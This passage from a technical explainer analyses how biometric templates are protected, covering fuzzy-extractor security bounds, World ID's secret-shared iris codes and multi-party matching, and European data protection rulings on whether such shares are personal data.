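PIPE and the earlier attacks did no better than guessing against Snapper-FE, but accuracy suffered. Across three collections, the share of genuine pairs accepted fell from 76.9–94.5% to 67.1–89.4%, and the FMR rose from 0.6–1.5% to 4.0–5.4%. A majority vote over 25 images at login raised acceptance from 85.1% to 93.4% and cut the FMR from 4.6% to 1.3%. The vote helps only at a live login, because a thief who has copied the record can test one image at a time.

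Prabhakar and colleagues prove that an attacker who tries Q guesses against the hashes finds an embedding close to the original with a probability of at most

2^(−H) + Q × 2^(−h) + N²/K

The first term covers guessing without the record, and H is the fuzzy min-entropy of faces. In the second, h is the least min-entropy that any block has once the attacker knows the blocks before it. The third covers the case where two blocks happen to share a hash key. N is the number of blocks and K is the number of possible keys. The proof treats the hash as a perfectly random function. Unlike some earlier proofs, it does not assume that embeddings follow a particular distribution, but it is useful only if h is large.

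The researchers left measuring h on real faces to future work, but their error rates imply an upper limit. Two strangers share at least four of the 21 blocks in 4% of comparisons, so they share at least 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 blocks on average. At least one block must therefore match between strangers at a rate of at least 0.16/21, or about once in 131 comparisons. The min-entropy of that block is at most log₂ 131, or about 7 bits. With h = 7, the second term reaches 1 after 128 guesses, and the proof then gives no guarantee. This leaves the failed attacks as the main evidence for the scheme's security, although, as with iris codes, it does not break the scheme.

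The FMR limit is even lower, at 4.6 bits, because an FMR of 4% means that about one stranger's photograph in 25 passes the check. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge this risk of impersonation but distinguish it from a loss of privacy, since a stranger's photograph that passes by chance reveals little about what the enrolled person looks like. They are right, so Snapper-FE, as tested, may hide faces fairly well and still be poor at keeping impostors out.

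### Searching a database of hashes

Fuzzy extractors normally check one claimed identity at a time, which makes deduplication slow. *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers* (Bienstock, Escudero and colleagues, 2026) adapts sample-then-lock so that a system can search for a face among everyone enrolled. The system converts each embedding into a 4,096-bit string, hashes many selections of those bits and stores the hashes in a lookup table. It processes a new scan the same way and reports a match if enough of the scan's hashes are already in the table. The search takes about the same time however many people have enrolled. The researchers, from the bank JPMorganChase, say one use is to prevent people from opening several accounts.

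The searchable table is fast because everyone in it shares the same bit positions and the same hash, but this also lets an attacker test each guess against the whole database at once. Simhadri and colleagues gave each lock its own random hash key, so an attacker has to repeat the work for every person. With a million people enrolled in the table and a false match rate of one in a billion, a single random face has about one chance in 1,000 of matching somebody. An attacker who doesn't care whom they match therefore faces about 10 bits of difficulty instead of 30.

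Bienstock and colleagues say the security of their scheme depends on biometric data having high entropy. They also argue that storing only hashes is better than encryption because there is no key to steal. Hashing does remove that risk, but anyone who copies a table of plain hashes can test as many guesses as they like, which a stored key can prevent.

### What AI-assisted cryptanalysis could change

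AI tools that find flaws in cryptography cannot change the FMR limit, which follows from counting, but they may find weaknesses in these schemes that people have missed. PIPE did this when it recovered faces from helper data that had resisted the earlier attacks. Published proofs are another likely target. Besides the error in the proof for sample-then-lock, Simhadri and colleagues found a flaw in the security argument for a modified version by Cheon and colleagues. The effect of a discovery would depend on what a scheme assumes. Sample-then-lock relies on a hash function and on the entropy of selected iris bits, while several post-quantum designs rely on the difficulty of solving noisy equations. An attack on those equations would not by itself open a sample-then-lock record.

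## How World ID splits iris codes among several parties

Designers of fuzzy extractors try to store nothing that a thief could turn back into a scan. World ID instead keeps every iris code, because it must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, but it splits the codes so that no single organisation can read one. By March 2026 World ID had nearly 18 million users in 160 countries, according to The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation*.

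### From the Orb to a proof without the iris

A person enrols by looking into the Orb, World's iris scanner. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green in *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* (Cryptography Engineering, 2023), the Orb tests whether the eyes belong to a living human, photographs the irises at high resolution and computes the iris code internally.

The Orb then encrypts the images and the code for the person's phone. They pass through a temporary server that cannot decrypt them, according to Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024). Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the Orb, states in its data retention policy (2025) that the Orb holds the data only for the seconds verification takes and then deletes them permanently.

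The next step checks whether the person has already enrolled. According to World, software divides the iris code into secret shares, pieces that look random on their own, and independent computers compare them with the shares of everyone already enrolled. If nobody matches, the person receives a World ID.

World ID does not use the iris code after that. The phone holds a private key, and the matching public key belongs to a set of verified people. When the person signs up for a service, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the service that the phone holds the private key for one of the public keys in the set and reveals nothing else. The phone also sends a nullifier, a number computed from a secret on the phone and the service's identity. A service that receives the same nullifier twice can tell that one person is trying to sign up twice, but two services cannot match their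 nullifiers to each other.

According to World's white paper, reproduced in World DAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, such a proof reveals nothing about the enrolment, including the iris code, as long as the private key does not leak. World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, replaced credentials tied to one device with accounts that work on several, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. It also introduced single-use nullifiers.

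A thief therefore cannot use an iris code to log in as its owner, or learn anything about the iris from the key. But strong proofs do not show that the iris data are safe, and the uniqueness check needs those data for as long as World enrols new people.

### Comparing codes that nobody can read

Secret sharing splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing until someone combines enough of them. Suppose three parties want to store the bit 1, using arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of every result. The software picks two random digits, say 4 and 9, and chooses the third so that the total ends in 1. Here the third digit is 8, because 4 + 9 + 8 = 21. Someone who sees only the 4 and the 9 learns nothing about the bit, because the third share is equally likely to be 7, which would make the bit 0, or 8, which would make it 1. More computing power does not help, which is why World calls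 its system quantum-secure.

The next table shows two four-bit codes split this way. The shares in each column add up to a number whose last digit is the bit above the column.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code A** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| A2 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| A3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Code B** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B1 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| B2 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
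| B3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The codes differ in two positions. Bloemen and colleagues calculate the number of differing bits, the Hamming distance, as

distance = (1s in A) + (1s in B) − 2 × (positions where both have a 1)

For these codes it is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2. Each party can add up its own shares, so the parties can count the 1s in each code without communicating. To count the positions where both codes have a 1, they have to multiply A by B, which means multiplying every row of A's shares by every row of B's. Each party can do part of this if it holds two of the three rows for each code. The last column below gives the last digit of each party's result.

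| Party | Rows it holds | Products it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 2 | A1·B1 + A1·B2 + A2·B1 | 1 |
| Y | 2 and 3 | A2·B2 + A2·B3 + A3·B2 | 7 |
| Z | 3 and 1 | A3·B3 + A3·B1 + A1·B3 | 4 |

The results add up to 12, and the last digit, 2, is the correct count. Each party then puts its numbers into the formula and gets its own share of the distance. X gets 3, Y gets 9 and Z gets 0. These shares also add up to 12, so the distance is 2.

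The parties run another protocol on these last shares to subtract the threshold and work out only whether the result is negative. They do not add up the shares, because that would reveal the distance. In the published protocol, they can also merge the answers for the whole database into one, so the output shows whether anyone matched but not who.

Bloemen and colleagues combine an iris code with its mask by writing a usable 1 as −1, a usable 0 as +1 and an unusable bit as 0. Multiplying two such codes position by position and adding the products gives the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements. The eight-bit codes from the earlier masked Hamming distance example have six usable positions and one difference, so the total is 5 − 1 = 4. If two codes match when fewer than 30% of their usable positions differ, the total must exceed 0.4 times the number of usable positions. For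 these codes that is 2.4, so they match.

The deployed version saves storage by using Shamir's secret sharing, which hides each secret value on a random straight line. The secret is the line's height at position 0, and each party receives the height at its own position. For a secret of 1 and a slope of 4, the parties at positions 1, 2 and 3 get 5, 9 and 13. A line through any one of these points could have any height at position 0, but two points fix the line, so 5 and 9 are enough to recover the 1. Comparing codes involves multiplying two lines, which gives a parabola, and a parabola takes three points to fix. Three parties therefore have to cooperate to compare codes, although any two could rebuild a code by combining their shares.

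### The published speed

Rewriting the distance as a multiplication made the system practical. Comparing one code with a million others bit by bit would require the parties to exchange about 3 GB, while the new method requires 2 MB.

The first version of the work, announced by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024), gave a speed of over a million comparisons a second on one processor core. The revised version gives 690,000 for codes of 12,800 bits. Eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors at each of the three parties raise the speed to 4.29 billion comparisons a second. Checking one sign-up against ten million stored codes requires 620 million comparisons, which would take about 15 minutes on a single core and about 0.14 seconds on the graphics processors.

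World gives a much lower figure for its running system, "up to 50 million pairwise uniqueness comparisons per second", quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). The two figures are probably consistent. If World counts each comparison of two people once, and each takes 62 comparisons of iris codes (31 rotations for each eye), 50 million of them come to 3.1 billion code comparisons per second.

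### From a readable database to outside operators

World reached this design in stages.

| Period | Who held the iris data | What the holders could read |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to 14 May 2024 | Worldcoin Foundation | Every iris code |
| From 15 May 2024 | Two affiliated companies, with one share each | Each new code, the masks and the Hamming distances |
| From 2025 | Outside operators | Whether a newcomer matched anyone |

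According to the Bavarian Data Protection Authority, the Foundation stored the codes as plain text during the first period. The Austrian company TACEO helped design the replacement. Its *MPC for Iris Code Uniqueness* credits Green with pointing out that a large collection of real iris codes could be valuable and risky even without names attached.

In May 2024 the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had moved the codes to secure multi-party computation (SMPC) and securely deleted the old system, including the codes. The Bavarian authority had not yet been able to verify this when it issued its decision.

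The two companies in the first SMPC version were Tools for Humanity and Worldcoin Europe GmbH, a subsidiary of the Foundation. The Foundation told the Bavarian authority that its contracts with both companies contained a penalty for merging the shares, but the penalty protected users only if the Foundation chose to enforce it.

This version also protected stored codes better than new ones, since the companies still received each new user's code in plain form. They could see the Hamming distances too. These similarity scores are the kind of information that the search attack by Galbally and colleagues used to reconstruct irises.

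In November 2024 the security company Least Authority completed an audit of a second version, which used three nodes instead of two and a different sharing scheme (*World*, 2024). In 2025 World launched "anonymized" multi-party computation, or AMPC. The nodes no longer receive readable codes or Hamming distances. The masks, which the earlier system shared in plain form, are now encrypted in transit, and the computation outputs only whether the codes match.

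### Who runs the nodes, and how many would have to collude

Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* listed four node operators in June 2025, namely the blockchain engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) in Germany, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), and the Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs a node. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site and a weaker source, also names the University of Engineering and Technology in Peru as a participant.

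In March 2026 TACEO launched a separate network of operators, and some of its services already handle other parts of World ID. But TACEO described its identity-matching service as still "in active integration", so its list of operators does not show who holds the iris shares.

In the published protocol, any two of the three parties can rebuild every code. The threshold could differ in the running system because there are four listed operators, some of which may share a node or do other work. Biometric Update also writes that Nethermind stores the anonymised data in a database. If that data included all the shares, Nethermind could rebuild the codes alone, but World describes comparisons across independent nodes, which suggests that each operator keeps only its own shares.

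Adding a third node did not in itself make collusion harder. Any two of the three nodes can rebuild a code together, so three pairs could now collude instead of one. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of pooling its shares, the total risk would have risen from 1% to about 3%. However, the operators are now separate organisations in different countries, which makes each pair much less likely to collude.

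An attacker could also get two sets of shares without either operator's consent, for example by breaking into both or obtaining court orders in two countries. Shared infrastructure would make this easier, and Bloemen and colleagues expected the parties' machines to sit in the same data centre, because checking ten sign-ups a second against ten million codes needs about 130 GB of traffic a second. If one cloud company hosted every node, it could in principle read all the shares. A bug in software that all the nodes run could also expose them.

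The protocol is also secure only against "semi-honest" parties, which follow the instructions but may try to learn from the data they see. Its security proof does not cover a party that changes its messages. Bloemen and colleagues write that all their protocols can be adapted to cover this case.

Another risk is that a former operator keeps its shares, and nobody can prove that it deleted them. The remaining operators can limit the damage by redrawing every line with a new slope and the same starting height, so that an old point from one operator and a new point from another are not on the same line. This does not help if a thief has two points from the same old line.

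### What merged shares give back

A thief can test guesses against a hashed template or a fuzzy extractor's record, but not against one operator's shares, because those fit every possible iris equally well. Anyone who has two operators' shares, however, can recover all 12,800 bits exactly with simple arithmetic.

The protection therefore depends on the operators keeping their shares apart, not on a one-way function. The word "anonymized" in AMPC describes the shares only while they are separate, because splitting the iris codes does not destroy the information in them.

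Better image generators do not weaken this protection. Template inversion works because similar faces give similar templates, and shares have no such pattern. Splitting the same iris code twice gives an operator two shares that look as unrelated as shares of two strangers' codes, so a model can learn nothing from a single operator's data, however large the model or the database.

Once someone has combined the shares, the attacks on plain iris codes apply, and better generators may produce irises that look more natural and match more systems. Improvements in AI therefore increase the harm from a breach without making the shares any easier to read. AI tools that find software flaws could also make a breach more likely by helping attackers break into the operators' computers, but this would not weaken the sharing scheme.

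The scheme can still fail if the software splits the codes badly. Least Authority's *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade Second Review* (2025), an audit of an upgrade that lets phones keep the iris code, found that the randomness of the slopes was "not adequate". In the example above, a party that knew the slope was 4 could subtract 4 from its share of 5 and read the secret. The auditors also advised against splitting the same iris repeatedly with different randomness, and suggested reducing the system's exposure to statistical attacks. They reviewed the code, so their findings do not show that anyone could have read shares in the running service.

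### Why World did not use fuzzy extractors or encryption

World's developers considered fuzzy extractors early on. *Biometric Uniqueness*, a design note written when Tools for Humanity still ran the uniqueness check, gives three reasons why hashing the iris codes would not be enough. Comparing hashes for a billion people would be slow. The iris may have enough entropy to tell eight billion people apart but too little to stop an attacker who tries every possibility. Adding entropy from outside would create a new secret that could leak.

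The second reason agrees with the limit that fuzzy min-entropy sets on any hashed database.

The note also acknowledges that "irreversibility cannot be mathematically proven" for iris codes, and presents this as the obstacle to publishing them on a blockchain. It plays down the risk from reconstructed images on the grounds that they look very different from the original and the Orb checks for a live eye. This is a fair argument about signing up with World a second time, but it doesn't address the use of reconstructed images to search other iris databases.

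One option in the note was to give each of several verifiers a fraction of the actual bits and have them exchange partial Hamming distances. This is much weaker than secret sharing, because each verifier would hold real information about the iris. A fifth of a face template was often enough to reconstruct a matching face, though nobody has published the same test for iris codes.

In *Biometric security at any scale*, the contractor Inversed Tech describes its work for World in 2024 and 2025. It reports evaluating fuzzy commitments (an early kind of fuzzy extractor), error-correcting codes and fully homomorphic encryption, among other methods, before multi-party computation became the core of the system. Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one server, but in *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition*, Karakosta, Alhedaithy and Knottenbelt (2026) measured its overhead at about 120,000 times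 that of an ordinary comparison. They cite an estimate of 37 MB for one encrypted 12,800-bit code. A share of the same code takes 25.6 kB, not counting the mask.

Encryption would also require trust, because someone must hold the key that decrypts the result. Designers can split the key among a committee, but if enough members colluded, they could decrypt the database.

Inversed Tech is also helping World replace comparison against every stored code with a graph search, which follows links between similar codes and examines only a small part of the database. This should keep the workload manageable as enrolment grows. But a search that skips most codes may miss a duplicate, and the operators may learn which records it visits unless the design hides them.

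### Copies on phones and checks of the face

World used to delete the Orb's images by default. Under Personal Custody, the phone keeps the images, metadata and iris code instead, according to World DAO. The table shows where each kind of data ends up.

| Data | Where they remain | What World says it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the eyes and face | The user's phone | The Orb's copy, after verification |
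| Complete iris code | The user's phone | The Orb's copy, after verification |
| Shares of the iris code | The operators' nodes | Nothing by default, because later sign-ups need them |
| Plain-text codes from before May 2024 | Nowhere, according to World | The whole database |

Tools for Humanity tells users that only they have a copy of their personal data. That is true only if the shares do not count as personal data, which is one of the points in dispute with data protection authorities.

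Keeping images on the phone moves the risk there. A thief who breaks into one phone gets one person's photographs without needing an inversion attack, whereas stealing two sets of shares would expose everyone.

In Face Authentication, the phone compares a new selfie with the stored image from the Orb to confirm that the person using the World ID is the one who enrolled. According to Worldcoin, the data do not leave the phone. This is verification, so it needs no central database. Face Authentication protects against the use of bought or stolen accounts, which the iris check cannot detect after enrolment.

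World expanded its face checks in 2026. Selfie Check, which combines face recognition with a test for a live person, gives the lowest of three levels of assurance, below official identity documents and the Orb, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. Zoom plans to build another face check, Deep Face, into its video meetings. In October, World began offering banks tools that include liveness checks, according to Singal (2026) in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

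A draft design for re-authentication would send the user's face image to a cloud enclave instead of checking it on the phone. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that is supposed to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. Matching software inside it would sign the result, and a zero-knowledge proof would tie that result to the person's credential. Bloemen and colleagues note that attackers regularly break the security guarantees of such hardware. A failure would expose the face image itself, so an attacker would not need to invert a template.

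### Whom each design asks people to trust

*BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compares several such systems by what data leave the user and who has to behave honestly. The comparison includes World's check on the phone, which the paper distinguishes from the draft cloud design. The paper also proposes its own system, BioBind, which connects a duplicate check to later logins and builds on BioZKFHE, a system that searches encrypted templates.

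| Design | What leaves the user's devices | Whom the user has to trust with biometric data |
|---|---|---|
| World ID iris check | Shares of the iris code | The Orb, and the operators not to pool their shares |
| World ID Face Authentication | Nothing | The phone and the app |
| World ID draft re-authentication | Face images | The enclave and its provider |
| BioZKFHE | Encrypted templates | The committee that can jointly decrypt |
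| BioBind, enrolment | A readable scan, at a staffed station | The station to erase the scan, and the committee |
| BioBind, later logins | Nothing readable | The capture device and the user's own phone or computer |

World's white paper calls the Orb the only trusted component in the system. That may be fair when the concern is whether credentials are issued honestly, but people who want their iris data to stay private must also trust the operators. BioBind's users must trust the enrolment station much as World's users must trust the Orb.

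Wang and colleagues also found that a person can enrol twice even when the comparison is private and correct. If someone starts two enrolments at the same moment, neither check finds a match because neither scan is in the database yet, and the person receives two credentials. The researchers reproduced this in a model of BioZKFHE's database. BioBind prevents it by cancelling an enrolment if the database has changed since the check. Wang and colleagues could not establish from World's published protocol whether World ID has an equivalent safeguard, and they did not audit the running service.

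BioBind is still a prototype. Its cameras and committee are simulated in software, and it was tested on faces instead of irises. People who deliberately changed their appearance escaped the duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts. Keeping the comparison on the user's side also makes a login slower, because preparing the proof took about 2.0 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds when the system trusted the capture device to do the matching.

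### A leak that lasts a lifetime

Two operators could pool their shares at any time, including long after someone stops using World ID, and one such failure would expose everyone at once. An 18-year-old who enrols today may need the code to stay secret for 60 years. If the chance of the shares coming together were 0.1% a year, the chance over 60 years would be about 6%. At 1% a year, it would be about 45%. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the real one.

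The operators' commitments may not last that long. In June 2026 Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity* reported layoffs and plans to shrink in most of World's markets. If the project ended, each university and company would have to delete its shares, and users would have to trust that they had done so.

If the codes leaked, World could change its iris software and compute new codes, perhaps from the images on people's phones. The leaked codes would then no longer match the new database directly. But an attacker could still reconstruct an iris from an old code and run it through the new software, since reconstructions can match in programs that weren't used to make them.

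Karakosta and colleagues write that an attacker with a leaked template could impersonate the person, combine the trait with false details to create a new identity, or search other databases to connect the person's activities. The last is the hardest to repair, because each new organisation that scans irises, such as a hospital, an employer or a border agency, gives the attacker another database to search. Someone whose code leaked at 18 could not prevent this by closing the account and would have to avoid iris scanners for the rest of their life.

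## How data protection authorities judge claims of irreversibility

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers only personal data. An operator whose templates are truly anonymous therefore needs nobody's consent to keep them and need not delete them when someone asks.

Whether data counts as personal can determine whether an organisation must delete it, as the World ID case shows. The Worldcoin Foundation told the Bavarian Data Protection Authority that users could have their iris codes deleted between 2 April and 8 May 2024. It then split the codes into shares under secure multi-party computation (SMPC). The Foundation considered that the shares were not personal data and that it therefore had no legal duty to delete them.

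### Personal, pseudonymous, biometric and anonymous data

Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the operator or someone else is reasonably likely to have the means to identify them. That likelihood depends on cost, time, current technology and foreseeable technical developments. Identification includes "singling out", which means distinguishing one person from everyone else, even without learning their name.

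| Category | Meaning | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Information relating to an identified or identifiable person | Yes |
| Pseudonymous | Personal data that nobody can attribute to a specific person without additional information, which the operator keeps separately and protects | Yes, at least for whoever can use that information |
| Biometric | Personal data computed from bodily or behavioural traits that allow or confirm unique identification | Yes, and using them to identify people uniquely is banned unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent |
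| Anonymous | Information that does not relate to an identifiable person, or no longer does | No |

None of these definitions depends on whether anyone can recover the original image. Even if a vendor proved that nobody could rebuild a face from a template, the template would still be biometric data, because it lets the vendor recognise the person at the next scan.

The GDPR regulates templates more strictly than photographs. A photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it with technology that can identify or authenticate the person. Computing a template is that kind of processing, so an operator that replaces photographs with templates may face stricter rules.

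### What the Bavarian authority ordered

The Bavarian authority (BayLDA) led the European investigation because the Foundation's only EU subsidiary is in Munich. It opened the case in April 2023 and announced its decision in December 2024. BayLDA coordinated the decision with the other European authorities concerned, according to its press release *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024).

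The authority reprimanded the Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024. It chose a reprimand, the mildest measure it considered, partly because the Foundation had been improving its security. It left open whether to impose a fine. The other main orders apply to both iris codes and shares, as far as the Munich subsidiary's activities are involved.

| Order | Deadline after the decision becomes final |
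|---|---|
| Delete the codes and shares collected from 24 July 2023 to 13 December 2024 | One week |
| Stop storing and comparing codes and shares until users can consent and demand erasure | One week |
| Give users a way to demand erasure | One month |
| Obtain explicit consent for storage and later comparisons | Two months |

Each of these orders carries a threatened penalty of €50,000 for the codes and another €50,000 for the shares.

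The Foundation asked users to consent only to the Orb computing their iris code and comparing it with the database. To keep the code and compare it with that of every new user, the Foundation relied on its "legitimate interest" in preventing double registration, a legal ground that does not require consent. The authority found that this permanent storage lasted longer and was more intrusive than the steps users had consented to. Users could withdraw their consent only between ticking a box in the app and visiting an Orb, which might be a few minutes.

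The Foundation replied that letting people withdraw would "fatally defeat the purpose" of World ID. The authority disagreed, because someone who deletes a code and enrols again still has only one valid World ID at a time. It acknowledged one problem: a person blocked by an online service could delete the code, enrol again and return unrecognised. It said the Foundation could ask connected services whether they had blocked the person before it deleted a code, and keep the code only if one of them had.

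This rule is less drastic than keeping everyone's iris code forever, but it creates a privacy risk that the authority did not discuss. World ID keeps a person's iris code separate from the nullifiers that represent them to each service, and a careless implementation of this check would link the two.

### Why iris codes are personal data

The Foundation argued that iris codes are not personal data because it does not link them to a name or a World ID. The authority distinguished neutral information, such as an account balance, which identifies no one until it is linked to a person, from identifiers such as iris codes, which single out one person by themselves. The Foundation also uses the code to decide whether to register someone and pay them cryptocurrency. The authority considered it contradictory to process data to tell people apart and then deny that the data relate to anyone.

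The Foundation also argued that outsiders could not reproduce its codes because they lacked the Orb's infrared cameras and its proprietary algorithm. The authority replied that a capable outsider could obtain or build both, and would need only a similar code, not an identical one. It described the algorithm as a standard method with minor changes, and said an employee, a hacker or an analysis of many codes could reveal it. World's iris software is now open source, so the Foundation can no longer rely much on secrecy.

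The authority was less convincing when it wrote that anyone could compute an iris code from good photographs on social media. The Foundation had objected that such pictures lack the resolution and infrared light its method requires, and the authority cited no test showing otherwise. But the authority's conclusion does not depend on this claim, because the Foundation can scan a person with its own Orbs and look for a match.

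In June 2024 the Foundation argued that an iris code cannot be an identifier because nobody can reconstruct the iris from it. The authority answered that the legal definitions of personal data and biometric data do not require reversibility. It is enough that the algorithm gives a different result for each person and that the operator can compute the result again from a new scan.

The same reasoning would apply beyond World ID to a cancelable template or a table of hashes, even one that resisted every inversion attack, if the operator used it to recognise people. Research showing that attackers can rebuild an iris strengthens the case for protecting the iris codes, but the authority did not need that research to apply the GDPR.

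The Foundation next cited *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment on dynamic IP addresses in which the EU Court of Justice said that data are not personal if identifying someone would be illegal, or would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant. The authority answered that a dynamic IP address changes between connections and identifies nobody without further records, whereas an iris code is permanent. It also denied that a ban on hacking makes the data anonymous, because by that reasoning stolen data would stop being personal once a thief had them.

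The dispute over the stricter rules for biometric data was about whether World ID identifies people or only sorts them into categories. The Foundation said that World ID only sorts people into new and existing users. The authority replied that sorting means reading a trait such as hair colour directly from the body, which requires no stored template. World ID can tell that a user is new only by comparing the person with everyone enrolled, which is identification. The authority cited an example from European guidelines, in which a shop recognises returning customers by their faces to show them tailored advertising. The shop identifies its customers even if it never learns their names.

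### Why splitting the codes did not make them anonymous

In the version of World ID that the authority examined, two companies each held one share of every code. The Foundation said that its contracts forbade merging the shares and that merging them was practically impossible. The authority classified the shares as pseudonymous at most, partly because of how that version worked.

Both companies processed the shares on the Foundation's behalf and had to follow its instructions. The authority compared this to one company keeping two databases and assigning a different employee to each. The companies also used the same cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, so only access rights separated the databases. The Foundation called it implausible that an attacker could break into both. The authority pointed to the theft of a master key for Microsoft's cloud and added that a government could demand both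 sets of shares.

These objections apply less to the current system, in which universities and other outside organisations hold the shares. The regulator wrote that its view might differ if an independent third party processed some of the shares on its own authority. But an outside operator is not independent in this sense if its contract requires it to follow World's instructions.

The authority's other argument would apply to any version of the system. It held that whether anyone can merge the shares is irrelevant, because the Foundation uses the unmerged shares every day to recognise people. Splitting the codes changed the calculation, but the system still established from a person's iris whether that person had enrolled. On this view, secret sharing can make a deduplication database much safer but cannot take it outside the GDPR.

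### Reconstruction as a security risk

Reconstruction does appear in the decision, in the part on Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires security appropriate to the risk. The authority wrote that a thief with plain-text codes could in some cases calculate fragments of the iris image. It listed several possible consequences:

- The fragments might reveal an illness such as a melanoma of the eye.
- Another biometric system might compute a valid code from them, even if they no longer matched the original image.
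- Someone might compare the codes with those in other databases and connect a person's records.
- Someone might enter a stolen code in another country's search system as that of a wanted criminal.

The published text cites no experiments for any of these risks, and some are better supported than others. Experiments by Galbally and colleagues provide good evidence for the risk of a match in another system. The health risk is more speculative, because published attacks have to fill in the detail that an iris code discards. A dark patch in a reconstruction may have nothing to do with the person's eye.

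The authority assumed that the codes need protection for about 80 years, because users can enrol at 18, so it considered risks up to 2100. It expected both law and technology to change by then, including through laws that might give governments access to the database. It also did not accept the Foundation's changes to the standard algorithm as a safeguard, partly because artificial intelligence could help to trace them back.

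For these reasons the authority found firewalls, two-factor authentication and restricted staff access insufficient. Encrypting the stored database did not solve the problem either, because the codes are readable in the server's memory whenever the system compares them. The Foundation could also read the codes itself, so a government could order it to hand them over. The authority required the codes themselves to be protected, so that a thief who got past every other barrier still could not read them.

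The authority named homomorphic encryption, Bloom filters and secure multi-party computation (SMPC) as suitable methods if the operator implements them well. Its choice of Bloom filters is questionable, because it wrote that reconstructing iris codes from them is very unlikely, but researchers have published an inversion attack on iris Bloom filters. It left the question of whether World's own SMPC system is secure enough to a separate proceeding.

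### World's appeal

World appealed. The company said the decision showed an urgent need for a clear and consistent European definition of anonymisation, according to DL News, a cryptocurrency news site. No court ruling on the appeal appears to have been published. The time limits for complying with the orders start only when the decision becomes final, so the appeal has postponed any duty to delete data.

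World also said that it no longer had the iris codes and could not retrieve a specific person's data. If so, this protects privacy but also makes erasure harder. In principle, users could show which record is theirs by scanning their eyes again, but World's published protocol can hide which record matched. To comply with the order, World might therefore have to add a search that reveals the matching record to its operators so that they can delete it.

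By October 2025, World's website listed its German operations as suspended until further notice, according to *Anregung einer amtswegigen Prüfung von „Worldcoin“* (2025), a letter in which the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works urged its national authority to intervene.

### The Spanish warning and codes on the phone

In 2024 Spain's data protection authority used an emergency measure to stop World's activities, and the company then agreed to stay out of Spain until the Bavarian authority had decided. In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the Spanish authority that it would reopen in Barcelona the following month. It cited three changes: the Orb's hardware designs were now public, users kept their own biometric data on their phones, and AMPC checked for duplicates without transferring or storing sensitive data. It also said that the Foundation no longer processed any data, because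 AMPC anonymised them once they left the Orb.

The Spanish authority replied with a formal warning (AEPD, 2026). It compared what the Orb does with each part of the legal definition of biometric data. The Orb applies specific technical processing to iris images and produces a code that shows whether the person has registered before. The authority concluded that the company could be processing biometric data, although the company said it did not aim to identify anyone.

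The AEPD questioned the phrase "your device" as a description of where users keep their codes, because in practice it seemed to mean the company's app on that device. The company would keep some control over the app, and users could reach their data only through it, so they did not seem to have full control. If the authority is right, moving the codes to phones reduces the harm from one large theft but does not end the company's legal responsibility for them.

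The authority also objected that the company's privacy documents did not state its legal grounds for processing biometric data, explain how users could exercise their rights, or tell them what the app might do with the iris data on their phones. The company's risk assessment did not settle whether a method without biometrics would work as well. The authority noted that checking a face locally against one stored record can be less intrusive than searching for a person among many, and asked the company to assess each function separately.

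The warning is weaker than the Bavarian decision as a judgment on the technology. Under the GDPR, an authority can issue a warning when planned processing might break the law, even if its information is incomplete. The Spanish authority reviewed documents and web pages rather than the running system, and the partly redacted published text does not settle whether AMPC shares are anonymous. The warning still had an effect, as the company postponed its return, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

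### When pseudonymous data are personal

On 4 September 2025, after the Bavarian decision, the EU Court of Justice gave a judgment that supports part of World's position. The case, C-413/23 P, concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the agency invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each name with a code that only the agency could link to a person. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive comments.

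The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled the Supervisor's decision in 2023 because the Supervisor had not examined whether Deloitte could identify the authors. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back, applying the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

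The court held that pseudonymous data are not always personal for everyone. If the safeguards actually prevent a recipient from identifying people, including by combining the data with other information, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the agency's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and the court judged that duty from the agency's position. The agency could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them.

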